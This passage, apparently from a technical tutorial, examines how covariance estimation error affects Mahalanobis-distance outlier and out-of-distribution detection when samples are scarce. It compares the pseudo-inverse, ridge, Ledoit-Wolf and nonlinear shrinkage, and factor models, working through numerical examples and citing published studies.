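The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the spread for large p and n. Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, give its range when the true eigenvalues are all 1:

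(1 - √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))²

When the true variance is the same in every direction and p/n = 0.5, the sample eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91. The sample therefore seems to vary 34 times as much in some directions as in others.

Inverting the sample covariance turns the eigenvalue 0.086 into a weight of 11.7 and 2.91 into a weight of 0.34, when both weights should be 1. These errors don't cancel, because the sample eigenvalues average 1 but their reciprocals average 1/(1 - p/n), which is 2 here.

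The eigenvectors are wrong too. Suppose one direction has a true variance of 2 and all the others have 1, again with p/n = 0.5. The formulas of Gavish and colleagues then give a largest sample eigenvalue of about 3, with an eigenvector about 55 degrees away from the true direction. If the true variance were below 1.71, the leading sample eigenvector would contain no information about that direction, however large p and n were.

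### When a typical normal point fails the test

For Gaussian data with p = 50 and n = 100, the squared distances of the training points always average p(n-1)/n = 49.5, whatever values the data take. This is close to the 50 expected when the covariance is known, so the training distances don't reveal the error in the estimated covariance.

A new point is independent of S, and its average squared distance is

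p × (n+1)/n × (n-1)/(n-p-2) = 50 × 1.01 × 99/48 ≈ 104

Inverting S causes nearly all of the increase over 50, by contributing a factor of 99/48, or 2.06. The 1% chi-square cutoff for 50 features is 76.2, so the detector rejects the typical normal point. The table shows how this changes as the sample shrinks, with 50 features throughout and all true eigenvalues equal to 1.

| n | Range of sample eigenvalues | Average training D² | Average new D² | New normal points above 76.2 |
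|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 to 1.50 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 49.8 | 67.6 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 49.5 | 104 | 83% |
| 60 | 0.008 to 3.66 | 49.2 | 375 | 99.9% |

Even 20 samples per feature leave the false-alarm rate at two and a half times its intended value.

With n = 100, the F distribution for new points gives a cutoff of about 195, which restores the 1% false-alarm rate but not the detector's power. At this cutoff, a point has to deviate by about 7 standard deviations in one direction to have an even chance of being flagged, compared with about 5 when the covariance is known.

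Cosmologists face the same problem when they estimate a covariance matrix from a limited number of simulations. *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* describes how the inverse of the estimate is biased upward. *Bayesian Control Variates for optimal covariance estimation* (2022) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the inverse by (n-p-2)/(n-1). For 50 features and 100 samples, this factor is 0.485 and lowers the average distance of new samples to 50.5.

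*Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026) separates this bias from the random error in the inverse, which remains after the correction. In the example, the corrected D² has a standard deviation of about 15 instead of 10, and the chi-square cutoff still flags about 6% of normal points. The correction worked well with about 12 samples per dimension in *Probing the limits of cosmological information from the Lyman-α forest* (2025), but it becomes less accurate as n approaches p, according to the same paper. The correction also multiplies every distance by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of points or the AUROC.

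### Fewer samples than dimensions

Subtracting the sample mean makes the n deviations add up to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the others. They therefore span at most n-1 dimensions, and the sample covariance matrix S has rank at most n-1. With 768 features and 100 samples, at least 669 of the eigenvalues are zero. Even with 768 samples, S would still be singular, because its rank would be at most 767.

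The usual workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which replaces each nonzero eigenvalue with its reciprocal and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. The detector then measures distance only within the space that the training deviations span.

In that space all the training points are generally equally far from the mean. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove this with a projection matrix. Let X be the matrix with the n training deviations as its rows, so that S = XᵀX/(n-1). The squared distances of the training points are the diagonal entries of

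X S⁺ Xᵀ = (n-1) X (XᵀX)⁺ Xᵀ = (n-1) P

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse and P is the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Each column adds up to zero, so this space lies inside the (n-1)-dimensional space of all columns of n numbers that add up to zero. If p is at least n-1 and the points have no exact redundancies, the columns fill that whole space. P then no longer depends on the data. It is the matrix that subtracts the average from a column of numbers, and each of its diagonal entries is 1 - 1/n. Every training point therefore has

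D² = (n-1)(1 - 1/n) = (n-1)²/n

With 20 points, the distance of any fitted point is at most 18.05. With enough features, every point reaches this maximum.

Pires and Branco also show that the squared distance between any two training points is 2(n-1). After whitening, three points therefore always form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The tetrahedron would be the same even if one of the four points were a recording error a thousand times larger than the rest, so the training distances can't identify an outlier or supply a cutoff.

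Other outlier tests also perform poorly with so few samples. Whenever p is at least n-1, for any training point there is a direction along which all the other points coincide and that point stands apart. Pires and Branco simulated 500 Gaussian datasets modelled on a colon cancer study with 2,000 genes, and ran five published outlier methods with the false-alarm rate set to 2.5%. Each method should have flagged about one of the 40 simulated tumour samples. Two methods that search for directions that reveal outliers flagged medians of 12 and 17. With only five of the genes, both medians fell to 2.

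Distances vary among new points, but their scale is misleading. With 768 independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and 100 training points, every training point has D² = 98, while a new point from the same distribution averages about 15. The new point's distance is smaller because only about an eighth of its squared deviation lies in the space that the detector measures, and S overstates the variance there almost eightfold. A cutoff of 98 taken from the training points would accept nearly everything.

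### Directions that never varied in training

A more serious fault of the pseudo-inverse is that it gives a distance of zero to any new point that differs from the training mean only in a direction in which the training data never varied.

Suppose the two thermometers agreed in every training reading, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance matrix then has eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, 1), where the thermometers agree, and 0 in the direction (1, -1), where they disagree. With the pseudo-inverse, the reading (2, -2) gets a squared distance of 0, even though it breaks the only pattern in the training data. The unremarkable reading (2, 2) gets 8/2 = 4.

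A ridge, by contrast, adds a small constant ε to every eigenvalue, which makes the matrix invertible and gives the direction of disagreement a large weight of 1/ε.

| Reading | D², pseudo-inverse | D², ridge of 0.001 | D², ridge of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| (2, -2) | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000,000 |
| (0.01, -0.01) | 0 | 0.2 | 200 |

As the ridge ε shrinks, the distance of (2, -2) grows without limit, so using a very small ridge is not equivalent to using the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse is also sensitive to rounding. The computer may return a zero eigenvalue as 10⁻¹⁵, and whether that direction then gets a weight of 0 or 10¹⁵ depends on the software's tolerance.

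The mathematics favours the ridge. Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2024), in *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection*, define D² as the largest value, over all directions a, of

(aᵀ(x - μ))² / (aᵀΣa)

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the largest value, over all directions a, of the point's squared deviation along a divided by the variance of the data along a. For an invertible Σ, this gives the usual formula. If the data have no variance along some direction and the point deviates along it, the ratio is infinite. The pseudo-inverse fails to give a true metric, because two different points can be at distance zero from each other. *Time Series Classification by Class-Specific Mahalanobis Distance Measures* (2010) in effect notes this failure when it contrasts the resulting singular matrix with the proper distance that shrinkage provides.

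An infinite distance is correct when a direction is constant because of a real regularity, such as two sensors that measure the same thing, but useless when it is constant only because the sample is small. A hundred samples of 768 features leave at least 669 directions without variation, and an ordinary new input will deviate in nearly all of them. Cochrane, Lyons and colleagues (2020) use the strict definition in *Anomaly detection on streamed data* and acknowledge that with too many features for the sample "essentially every sample is non-conformant". They measure the distance to the nearest training example rather than to the mean, and split the training data in half to estimate how far apart normal examples usually are.

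The same kind of split can show which case applies. The designer fits the detector on one part of the data and checks how far the held-out points deviate in the directions with no training variance. If they hardly deviate, the regularity is probably real and a large deviation should trigger an alarm. If they deviate substantially, the sample was too small, and the held-out deviations show roughly how much variance those directions should have had. The designer can account for either result by choosing the size of the ridge, because adding ε to the diagonal of the covariance matrix amounts to assuming a standard deviation of √ε in the directions that never varied.

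Some designers discard these directions on purpose. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the directions that explain 99.5% of the variance of a network's features, which removes up to 90% of the dimensions and makes the covariance much easier to estimate. *ReMaD* also drops them as noise. Dropping them may raise scores on a benchmark whose OOD inputs differ in the directions that remain. By contrast, *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) suggests that the pseudo-inverse may harm detection in small samples of language data.

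For a detector meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, the ridge's errors are easier to tolerate than the pseudo-inverse's. Too small a ridge causes false alarms, which show up when the detector is tested on held-out normal data. The pseudo-inverse's error is to accept unfamiliar inputs, which no test on normal data can reveal. Shrinkage estimation addresses how large the ridge constant should be and whether it should be the same in every direction.

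### How large a shift the detector can see

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated the case where n exceeds p. They drew n training points and n test points from a Gaussian with uncorrelated features of variance 1, fitted the mean and covariance to the training points, and compared the distances of the two groups. Their main setting had 2,000 features and 5,000 points, close to the 2,048 features of the image classifier ResNet-101 and the 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

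In that setting, they concluded that the detector would recognise OOD inputs only at a distance D above 62. With 20,000 training points, this threshold fell to 50. Both are distances from the fitted model, and estimation error stretches their scale. Under the true mean and covariance, a typical normal point would lie at about 45.

They then generated OOD points from the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by r standard deviations, and used Welch's t statistic to measure how well the detector separated them from normal test points. At r = 8, they judged the detector unable to tell the two groups apart with n = 5,000, where the statistic was 39. It rose to 154 with n = 50,000. At r = 32, the estimation error no longer mattered.

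Much of that rise comes from the larger test set, because a t statistic grows with the square root of the number of test points even when the overlap between the groups stays the same. If the distances are roughly normal, the AUROC is the normal cumulative distribution function evaluated at t/√n.

| Training points | t statistic | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 95 | 0.75 |
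| 50,000 | 154 | 0.75 |
| true mean and covariance | – | 0.76 |

A shift of 8 standard deviations is hard to detect among 2,000 features even with perfect estimates, because random variation in the other 1,999 directions hides it. Estimation error makes detection somewhat harder. Under Gaussian theory, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a shift has an even chance of detection when it is about 12 standard deviations if the covariance is known, 14 with 5,000 training points and 19 with 2,500. The loss becomes severe only as the number of training points falls towards the number of features.

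Another of their simulations had 2,000 features and two clusters of 1,000 training points each, with a tied covariance (one matrix for both clusters, computed from each point's deviation from its own cluster's mean). Those deviations have rank at most 1,998, so the matrix was singular, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours and needs no covariance matrix, scored above 0.8. With 10,000 points per cluster, the Mahalanobis detector came much closer to the local outlier factor.

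A broken correlation is far easier to detect than a shift. When Maciejewski and colleagues gave 1,000 of the normal features a correlation of 0.5 and left the OOD features uncorrelated, the t statistic for r = 8 and n = 20,000 rose from 95 to 1,278, which corresponds to almost perfect separation. The correlation halves the normal data's variance in 999 directions, and the OOD points vary more than that in all of them.

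### Estimation error or unsuitable features

More samples reduce estimation error, but they don't help if the features fail to distinguish the OOD inputs or if a single mean and covariance describe the data badly. Maciejewski and colleagues' tests on real networks let us distinguish these problems. They trained ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of different objects, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers, as OOD inputs. The gap in the table is the t statistic between training and test distances, averaged over the classes.

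| Distance | Images behind each covariance matrix | Training-test gap | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 5,000 | 40.1 | 0.859 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis, tied covariance | 50,000 | 8.8 | 0.782 | 0.911 |
| Euclidean | none | 8.9 | 0.874 | 0.930 |

Tying the covariance cut the gap to the level of the Euclidean distance, which has no covariance to estimate. If estimation error had been the main problem, detection should have improved, but it improved only slightly on SVHN and became clearly worse on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that the classes have different shapes. Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found that the two clusters of outputs had visibly different covariances, so one shared matrix would fit both poorly. Another possible reason is that the low-variance directions of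 these features don't separate the two sets of photographs. The Euclidean distance gives those directions no extra weight, and it did best on both SVHN and CIFAR-100.

Extra features can also help if the sample is large enough. Cochrane and colleagues summarised the pen strokes of handwritten digits with lists of 3 to 63 features and tested whether their detector could tell one digit from the others. The AUROC rose from 0.901 with 3 features to 0.989 with 63. They had about 750 training examples per digit, or about 12 per feature for the longest list. They expect very long lists to weaken the detector again.

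### When samples are not independent

All these calculations assume that the n samples are independent. Successive video frames or robot states are correlated, like the paper-machine readings taken one second apart, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

Suppose each feature has a correlation of ρ = 0.95 between consecutive frames, and the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. For Gaussian data, the entries of S are then about as uncertain as with n(1 - ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) independent frames. For n = 10,000 frames, that is about 510, fewer than the 768 features of a typical network. S would normally still be invertible because no two frames are identical, so checking its rank would not reveal the shortage.

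Comparing training distances with held-out distances would reveal a poor covariance estimate only if the held-out frames come from separate recordings. If the designer splits a single recording at random, almost every held-out frame has a near-copy in the training set, so the two sets of distances look similar however poor the estimate is.

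## Shrinkage estimators of the covariance

A ridge makes a singular sample covariance invertible but leaves open how large the ridge should be. Linear shrinkage supplies a rule. It replaces the sample covariance S with a weighted average of S and a much simpler matrix, the target, which needs very little data to estimate. The usual version is

Σ̂ = (1 - ρ)S + ρmI

where I is the identity matrix, m is the average eigenvalue of S, and ρ, the intensity, lies between 0 and 1. The target mI describes uncorrelated features that all have variance m.

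If v is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, then

Σ̂v = [(1 - ρ)λ + ρm]v

so v is also an eigenvector of Σ̂. Shrinkage keeps every eigenvector and moves every eigenvalue the same fraction ρ of the way to the average. With ρ = 0.5, eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 5 become 1, 1.5 and 3.5. This counteracts the excess spread of the sample eigenvalues. No eigenvalue can end up below ρm, so the result is invertible even with fewer samples than features.

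The formula equals (1 - ρ)(S + εI), with ε = ρm/(1 - ρ), so the squared distances are those of a ridge detector divided by 1 - ρ. The two detectors therefore rank points identically and have the same AUROC. Linear shrinkage only adds a way to choose ε.

### The Ledoit-Wolf intensity

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, choose the shrinkage intensity that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate. They measure the size of a matrix A by ‖A‖², the sum of its squared entries divided by p, so the identity matrix has size 1. They assume the mean is known, so the sample covariance S is the average of the n matrices xxᵀ, where x is a sample's deviation from that mean.

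Let m be the true average eigenvalue for now. The error of the estimate has two parts:

Σ̂ - Σ = (1 - ρ)(S - Σ) + ρ(mI - Σ)

The first part is random and averages to zero, because S is unbiased. The second part is fixed. When the sum is squared and averaged, the cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

E‖Σ̂ - Σ‖² = (1 - ρ)²β² + ρ²α²

Here β² = E‖S - Σ‖² is the sampling variance of S, and α² = ‖Σ - mI‖² is the squared bias of the target, which equals the variance of the true eigenvalues around their average. The derivative with respect to ρ is -2(1 - ρ)β² + 2ρα², and it is zero at

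ρ = β²/(α² + β²)

The error at this intensity is α²β²/(α² + β²), which is smaller than both α² and β². Shrinkage removes a fraction ρ of S's error, so a noisy S needs heavy shrinkage and also benefits the most from it.

Suppose there are 100 features and 50 samples, the data are Gaussian with a known mean, and half the true eigenvalues are 1 and half are 3. The average eigenvalue is 2 and every eigenvalue is 1 away from it, so α² = 1. For Gaussian data the sampling variance is

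β² = (average squared eigenvalue + pm²)/n = (5 + 100 × 4)/50 = 8.1

The best intensity is 8.1/9.1, or 0.89, and it cuts the error from 8.1 to 0.89. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the target, which uses only the average eigenvalue of S and would give an error of about 1 by itself. The equivalent ridge constant is 16.2, more than five times the largest true eigenvalue.

With 500 samples the best shrinkage intensity would be 0.45, and with 5,000 it would be 0.07. The ratio of samples to features matters more than the number of samples. Ledoit and Wolf compare estimating the covariance of 100 variables from 200 observations to estimating the variance of one variable from two.

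The shrunken eigenvalues in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.33, compared with 1 for the true eigenvalues and 3.0 for the sample eigenvalues. They are deliberately less spread out than the true eigenvalues because the sample eigenvectors point in the wrong directions. The true variance along a wrong direction is a weighted average of the true eigenvalues, so these variances lie closer to the mean than the eigenvalues do.

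### Estimating the intensity from data

Neither α² nor β² is observable, because both depend on Σ. But the argument that removed the cross term also shows that α² + β² = δ², where δ² = E‖S - mI‖² is the expected spread of the sample eigenvalues around m. The data supply an estimate of δ² directly:

1. Estimate m by the average eigenvalue of S.
2. Estimate δ² by ‖S - mI‖².
3. Estimate β² by (1/n²) Σₖ ‖xₖxₖᵀ - S‖², where the sum runs over the n samples. S is an average of n matrices, and the scatter of the terms in an average reveals how uncertain the average is.
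4. If the estimate of β² exceeds that of δ², reduce it to that value. Then set ρ = β²/δ².

This procedure works for non-Gaussian data if the eighth moments are bounded on average, which excludes very heavy tails, and if the squared features meet a mild condition on how they vary together. Ledoit and Wolf prove that the estimated intensity works as well as the ideal one when p and n grow together with a bounded ratio. In their simulations, 20 samples and 20 features were usually enough for the theory to hold well. The proof also assumes independent samples. Correlated frames contain less information than their number suggests, but they make step 3 underestimate β², so the procedure shrinks too little.

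### What shrinkage does to joint novelty

The thermometer readings from the first section have unit variances and correlation 0.9, so m = 1 and shrinkage multiplies the correlation by 1 - ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the eigenvalue for the direction in which the two readings disagree rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and D² for (2, -2) falls from 80 to 8/0.55, or 14.5. At ρ = 0.89, the eigenvalue is 0.901 and D² is 8.9, which is below the 1% chi-square cutoff of 9.21.

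The chi-square cutoff is wrong for the shrunken distance, so a fair test needs a recalibrated one. At ρ = 0.89, the shrunken matrix understates the variance along the diagonal where the thermometers agree, giving 1.10 instead of 1.9. This increases the distances of ordinary readings, and the old cutoff would flag 2.2% of them. A cutoff of 11.6 flags 1%, but it still misses (2, -2).

| ρ | Correlation after shrinkage | D² of (2, 2) | D² of (2, -2) | Recalibrated 1% cutoff | Smallest disagreement flagged, in degrees |
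|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 4.2 | 80 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.89 | 0.10 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 12.7 | 5.0 |

The last column is for pairs with one reading above the mean and the other equally far below it. The difference between the two thermometers normally has a standard deviation of 0.45 degrees, so at ρ = 0.89 the readings must differ by about ten standard deviations before the detector flags them. The detector starts to miss (2, -2) at about ρ = 0.75.

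For two thermometers on their own, with 20 readings, the Ledoit-Wolf rule would give an intensity of only about 0.19, and (2, -2) would still have a D² of about 30. Heavy shrinkage is a danger when a strongly correlated pair is among many other features, because the same intensity applies to all of them.

Suppose the two thermometers are part of a set of 100 features, and the other 98 are uncorrelated with variance 1. With 1,000 samples, the pair's correlation is known to within about 0.006. But one correlated pair gives an α² of only 0.016, while the sampling errors of all 5,050 distinct entries give a β² of 0.101. The best intensity is therefore 0.86, which reduces the pair's correlation from 0.9 to 0.12. If the other features take typical values, the pair's disagreement at (2, -2) adds 80 to D² under the true covariance, for a total of about 178, well above the 1% cutoff of 136. Under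 the shrunken covariance it adds about 9, for a total of about 107, and the detector does not flag the point.

Ledoit and Wolf describe the same effect as a strength. If the true covariance has eigenvalues near zero because some variables nearly duplicate others, their estimate is better conditioned than the true covariance, since the shrinkage target has no near-duplicates and a small sample provides too little evidence to outweigh it. This helps when one needs a stable inverse, for example to choose a portfolio of stocks, but a detector of joint novelty depends on those near-zero eigenvalues.

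### What the alternatives assume

Every repair for a shortage of samples replaces missing data with an assumption. The table lists the main ones.

| Estimator | Covariance used in D² | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Identity target | (1 - ρ)S + ρmI | variances are similar and correlations weak |
| Diagonal target | (1 - ρ)S + ρ diag(S) | correlations are weak |
| Diagonal only | diag(S) | there are no correlations |
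| Fixed ridge | S + εI | the designer knows a sensible minimum variance |
| Regularised discriminant analysis | a mixture of class, pooled and identity matrices | classes have similar covariances |
| Oracle approximating shrinkage | identity target with a different ρ | the data are Gaussian |
| Principal-component truncation | leading eigenvectors only | anomalies show up in the high-variance directions |
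| Factor model | BBᵀ + Ψ | a few common causes produce all the correlations |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | eigenvectors of S with individually corrected eigenvalues | p and n are both large, and no direction is special in advance |

Shrinking toward the identity target makes the Mahalanobis distance depend on the features' units, which it normally does not. If the first thermometer reports hundredths of a degree, its variance becomes 10,000 and the average eigenvalue about 5,000. At ρ = 0.5, the second thermometer's variance rises from 1 to about 2,500, so its readings have almost no effect on D², and (2, 2) and (2, -2) both get a D² of about 5.3. Standardising each feature first avoids this, as does using the diagonal target diag(S), which is S with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. The diagonal target keeps each feature's variance and shrinks only the covariances.

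Shrinking fully toward the diagonal target gives the diagonal estimator, with which the Mahalanobis distance standardises each feature and ignores correlation. This estimator needs only p variances, which can be estimated fairly well even from a small sample. The detector can still catch a point that deviates moderately on many features at once.

A fixed ridge works well when the measurement precision is known. If each sensor has a noise variance of 0.01, no direction should have a true variance below that, and setting ε = 0.01 builds in this minimum without erasing correlations above the noise. A tiny ε chosen only to make S invertible leaves nearly all of its estimation error in place. Ledoit and Wolf make this objection to older estimators that add a small measurement-error variance to the diagonal.

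Jerome Friedman designed regularised discriminant analysis (1989) for classification with few examples per class. It first averages a class's covariance matrix with the pooled matrix for all classes, then shrinks the result towards a multiple of the identity. Each step has one parameter, and cross-validation picks the pair that classifies held-out examples best. The first step uses data from the other classes instead of assuming weak correlation, so it can preserve a correlation that all classes share. But classification accuracy is a poor way to choose the amount of shrinkage for a detector, because the directions that separate the known classes may be unrelated to those in which unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones.

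### Choosing the intensity under a Gaussian assumption

If the data are Gaussian, Σ alone determines the sampling variance β², and the best intensity has an exact formula in terms of Σ. Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, use this to improve on the Ledoit-Wolf rule in small samples. They insert an initial guess for Σ into the formula, use the resulting intensity to compute a better guess, and repeat. The iterations converge to a limit that can be written down directly:

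ρ = [(1 - 2/p) tr(S²) + tr(S)²] / [(n + 1 - 2/p)(tr(S²) - tr(S)²/p)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and any value above 1 becomes 1. They call this oracle approximating shrinkage, since an oracle that knew Σ could use the exact formula.

With a single sample, S equals xxᵀ, so the scatter computed in step 3 of the Ledoit-Wolf procedure is zero, and so is the intensity, even though S has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The oracle approximating formula gives an intensity of 1, which is far more sensible. For a typical dataset from the example with 100 features and 50 samples, it gives about 0.89, the same as the ideal intensity.

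The method assumes Gaussian data, so it shrinks too little when the data are heavy-tailed. Heavy tails make the sample covariance S noisier than the Gaussian formula allows for, and the method treats some of the extra spread in the eigenvalues as real structure. The Ledoit-Wolf estimate of β² uses the observed scatter of the samples, so it responds to heavy tails.

Both derivations assume a known mean. *Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) extends the oracle approximating approach to data without a known mean or a constant scale, and compares it with the Ledoit-Wolf rule on 100 features for a range of sample sizes. According to *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018), the closed-form intensities are close to optimal when their assumptions hold, but they apply only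 to the sample covariance and simple targets. Leave-one-out cross-validation can also choose the intensity for other targets and starting estimates.

### Truncation and factor models

Principal-component truncation and factor models both identify a few directions that carry most of the variance, but they treat the others in opposite ways. Truncation gives the remaining directions zero weight, so it can miss (2, -2) completely.

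In a factor model, the covariance is BBᵀ + Ψ. B has one column for each common cause, or factor, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances, one for each feature. For the thermometers, the single factor is the temperature of the room. It contributes 0.9 to every entry of the covariance matrix, and independent noise in each thermometer adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry. This reproduces the true covariance exactly, so (2, -2) still has a D² of 80.

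Factor models also have far fewer parameters to estimate. For 100 features and five factors, B and Ψ have at most 600 free entries, compared with 5,050 for an unrestricted covariance matrix. But the number and kind of factors must be roughly right, because the model sets any correlation the factors miss to zero, as the diagonal estimator does. Ledoit and Wolf warn that a structure imposed without prior knowledge is usually wrong, and the resulting estimate may bear little resemblance to the true covariance. If the designer knows the structure, for example that certain sensors measure the same quantity, a factor model is probably the best way to keep joint novelty detectable with few samples.

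### Nonlinear shrinkage

Linear shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of S and moves all the eigenvalues towards their average. Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the same eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue separately. For the sample eigenvector uᵢ, the ideal replacement for λᵢ is uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, the true variance of the data along that direction. Ledoit and Wolf (2015) explain that a formula for this variance yields the best estimator among those that favour no direction in advance.

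The true variance depends on Σ, but when p and n are large the sample eigenvalues as a group contain enough information to estimate it. Robinson, Malinas and colleagues (2022), in *An Improvement on the Hotelling T² Test Using the Ledoit-Wolf Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimator*, give the version they use:

dᵢ = λᵢ / |1 - p/n - (p/n)λᵢs(λᵢ)|²

The quantity s(λᵢ) is a complex number computed from a smoothed histogram of all the sample eigenvalues. If S is singular, its zero eigenvalues all get the same positive value instead. The correction depends on nearby eigenvalues, so an isolated eigenvalue changes little, while clustered eigenvalues that sampling error has spread out move closer together again.

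This makes a large difference to the correlated pair among 100 features. With 1,000 samples, the 98 unrelated features produce sample eigenvalues between about 0.47 and 1.73, while the pair's disagreement produces one near 0.09, far outside that range. Linear shrinkage raises this eigenvalue to 0.87, but nonlinear shrinkage distinguishes it from sampling noise and raises it only to 0.11. The table gives approximate contributions of the pair's disagreement to D², calculated from large-sample theory. The contribution under the true covariance is 80.

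| Samples | Linear intensity | Contribution, linear shrinkage | Contribution, nonlinear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.97 | 8 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 9 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 18 | 79 |

With 1,000 samples, nonlinear shrinkage restores the detection that linear shrinkage lost. With 200 samples, it preserves part of the signal, but the expected total of about 130 is still below the cutoff. When there are fewer samples than features, the direction of disagreement cannot be distinguished from the many directions in which the sample happens not to vary, and correcting the eigenvalues cannot recover it.

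### Why the most accurate covariance need not give the best detector

The Ledoit-Wolf intensity minimises the squared error in Σ, but a detector uses the inverse of Σ, so errors that are equal by this criterion can affect the detector very differently. For example, estimating the thermometers' smaller eigenvalue as 0.2 instead of 0.1 adds as much to the squared error as estimating the larger one as 2.0 instead of 1.9. But the first mistake halves the D² of (2, -2), from 80 to 40, while the second only lowers the D² of (2, 2) from 4.2 to 4.0.

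Gavish and colleagues therefore measure the error in the inverse directly. Their loss is the largest error in D² over all points one unit from the mean. They assume the data consist of a signal confined to a few directions plus noise of equal variance in all directions, and they aim to estimate the distance that the signal alone would give. The best estimator under this loss corrects the upward bias of the large eigenvalues of the sample covariance and then inverts them. It gives zero weight to every eigenvalue that noise alone could have produced.

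Tests on noisy points from a curved surface in 100 dimensions compared the new estimator with the classical method, which subtracts the noise variance from each eigenvalue and inverts the positive results. At one test point, with 1,000 samples, the new estimator reduced the average relative error in the distance by a factor of 42. With 100 samples and twice the noise, it reduced the error by only about a quarter.

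This estimator recovers its target distance well but would detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. That distance excludes every direction outside the signal, so an input that differs only in those directions can score zero, as with the pseudo-inverse. The loss also penalizes errors that don't affect detection, such as doubling every D².

What a detector needs is a large gap between normal and anomalous scores relative to their random variation. Robinson and colleagues apply this idea to Hotelling's T² test. Writing P for the estimated precision matrix and μ for the difference between the two group means, they maximise the signal-to-noise ratio

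(μᵀPμ)² / (μᵀPΣPμ)

Multiplying P by a constant doesn't change this ratio. If the difference is equally likely to point in any direction, the best estimator that keeps the eigenvectors of S weights each eigenvector uᵢ by 1/(uᵢᵀΣuᵢ). Nonlinear shrinkage estimates these weights.

Their simulations used 200 features and two groups of 150 samples each. The true covariance had 160 eigenvalues equal to 1, and the other 40 rose to a maximum of about 1, 100 or 10,000. The competing tests were the ordinary T² test, a ridge test whose constant they tuned using the true covariance, and two tests that in effect replace the covariance with the identity.

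| Largest true eigenvalue | Result |
|---|---|
| about 1 | all methods about equal, except the ordinary T² test, which did worse |
| 100 | nonlinear shrinkage and the ridge about equal, then the ordinary T² test; identity-type tests at chance level |
| 10,000 | nonlinear shrinkage best |

In the middle row, the ordinary test beat the tests that ignored the covariance, despite its estimation error, so heavy shrinkage towards the identity can make detection worse. The row also shows that a well-chosen ridge can match nonlinear shrinkage when the eigenvalues are only moderately unequal, although this ridge was chosen using the true covariance.

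### One test point and the direction of the anomaly

An outlier detector judges a single point, and Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, show that this changes the criterion. In many dimensions, the main source of randomness in a point's D² is the point's own deviation from its mean, summed over all directions. For a weak anomaly, they therefore maximise

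μᵀPμ / √tr(PΣPΣ)

where the denominator is proportional to the standard deviation of D² for normal Gaussian points.

The best weight for each direction depends on where anomalies tend to lie. If the eigenvectors were known exactly, it would be the expected squared anomaly in that direction divided by λ², where λ is the variance of normal data in that direction. When anomalies have the same shape as the data, so that they are larger where the data vary more, the best weight is 1/λ, as in the Mahalanobis distance. When anomalies are equally likely in all directions, it is 1/λ², and the direction where the thermometers disagree would weigh 361 times as much as the one where they agree, instead of 19 times. So even with the true covariance, the Mahalanobis distance is not always the best detector, and for weak anomalies of unknown direction it gives too little weight to the low-variance directions.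 Shrinkage towards the identity reduces that weight further.

Estimation error limits a real detector's performance because the smallest eigenvalues are the least reliable. Robinson and Latimer derive a nonlinear formula that accounts for this error under a given assumption about the anomalies. They tested it on 200 features and 300 training samples in 3,000 simulated trials, with cutoffs that gave all methods the same false-alarm rate. With anomalies in all directions, the method's advantage grew as the eigenvalues became more unequal. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it detected up to 50% more anomalies than the leading alternatives. When the simulated anomalies had the shape of the data but the method assumed all directions were equally likely, it lost its lead but remained competitive. With the correct assumption, it roughly tied with Ledoit and Wolf's nonlinear shrinkage.

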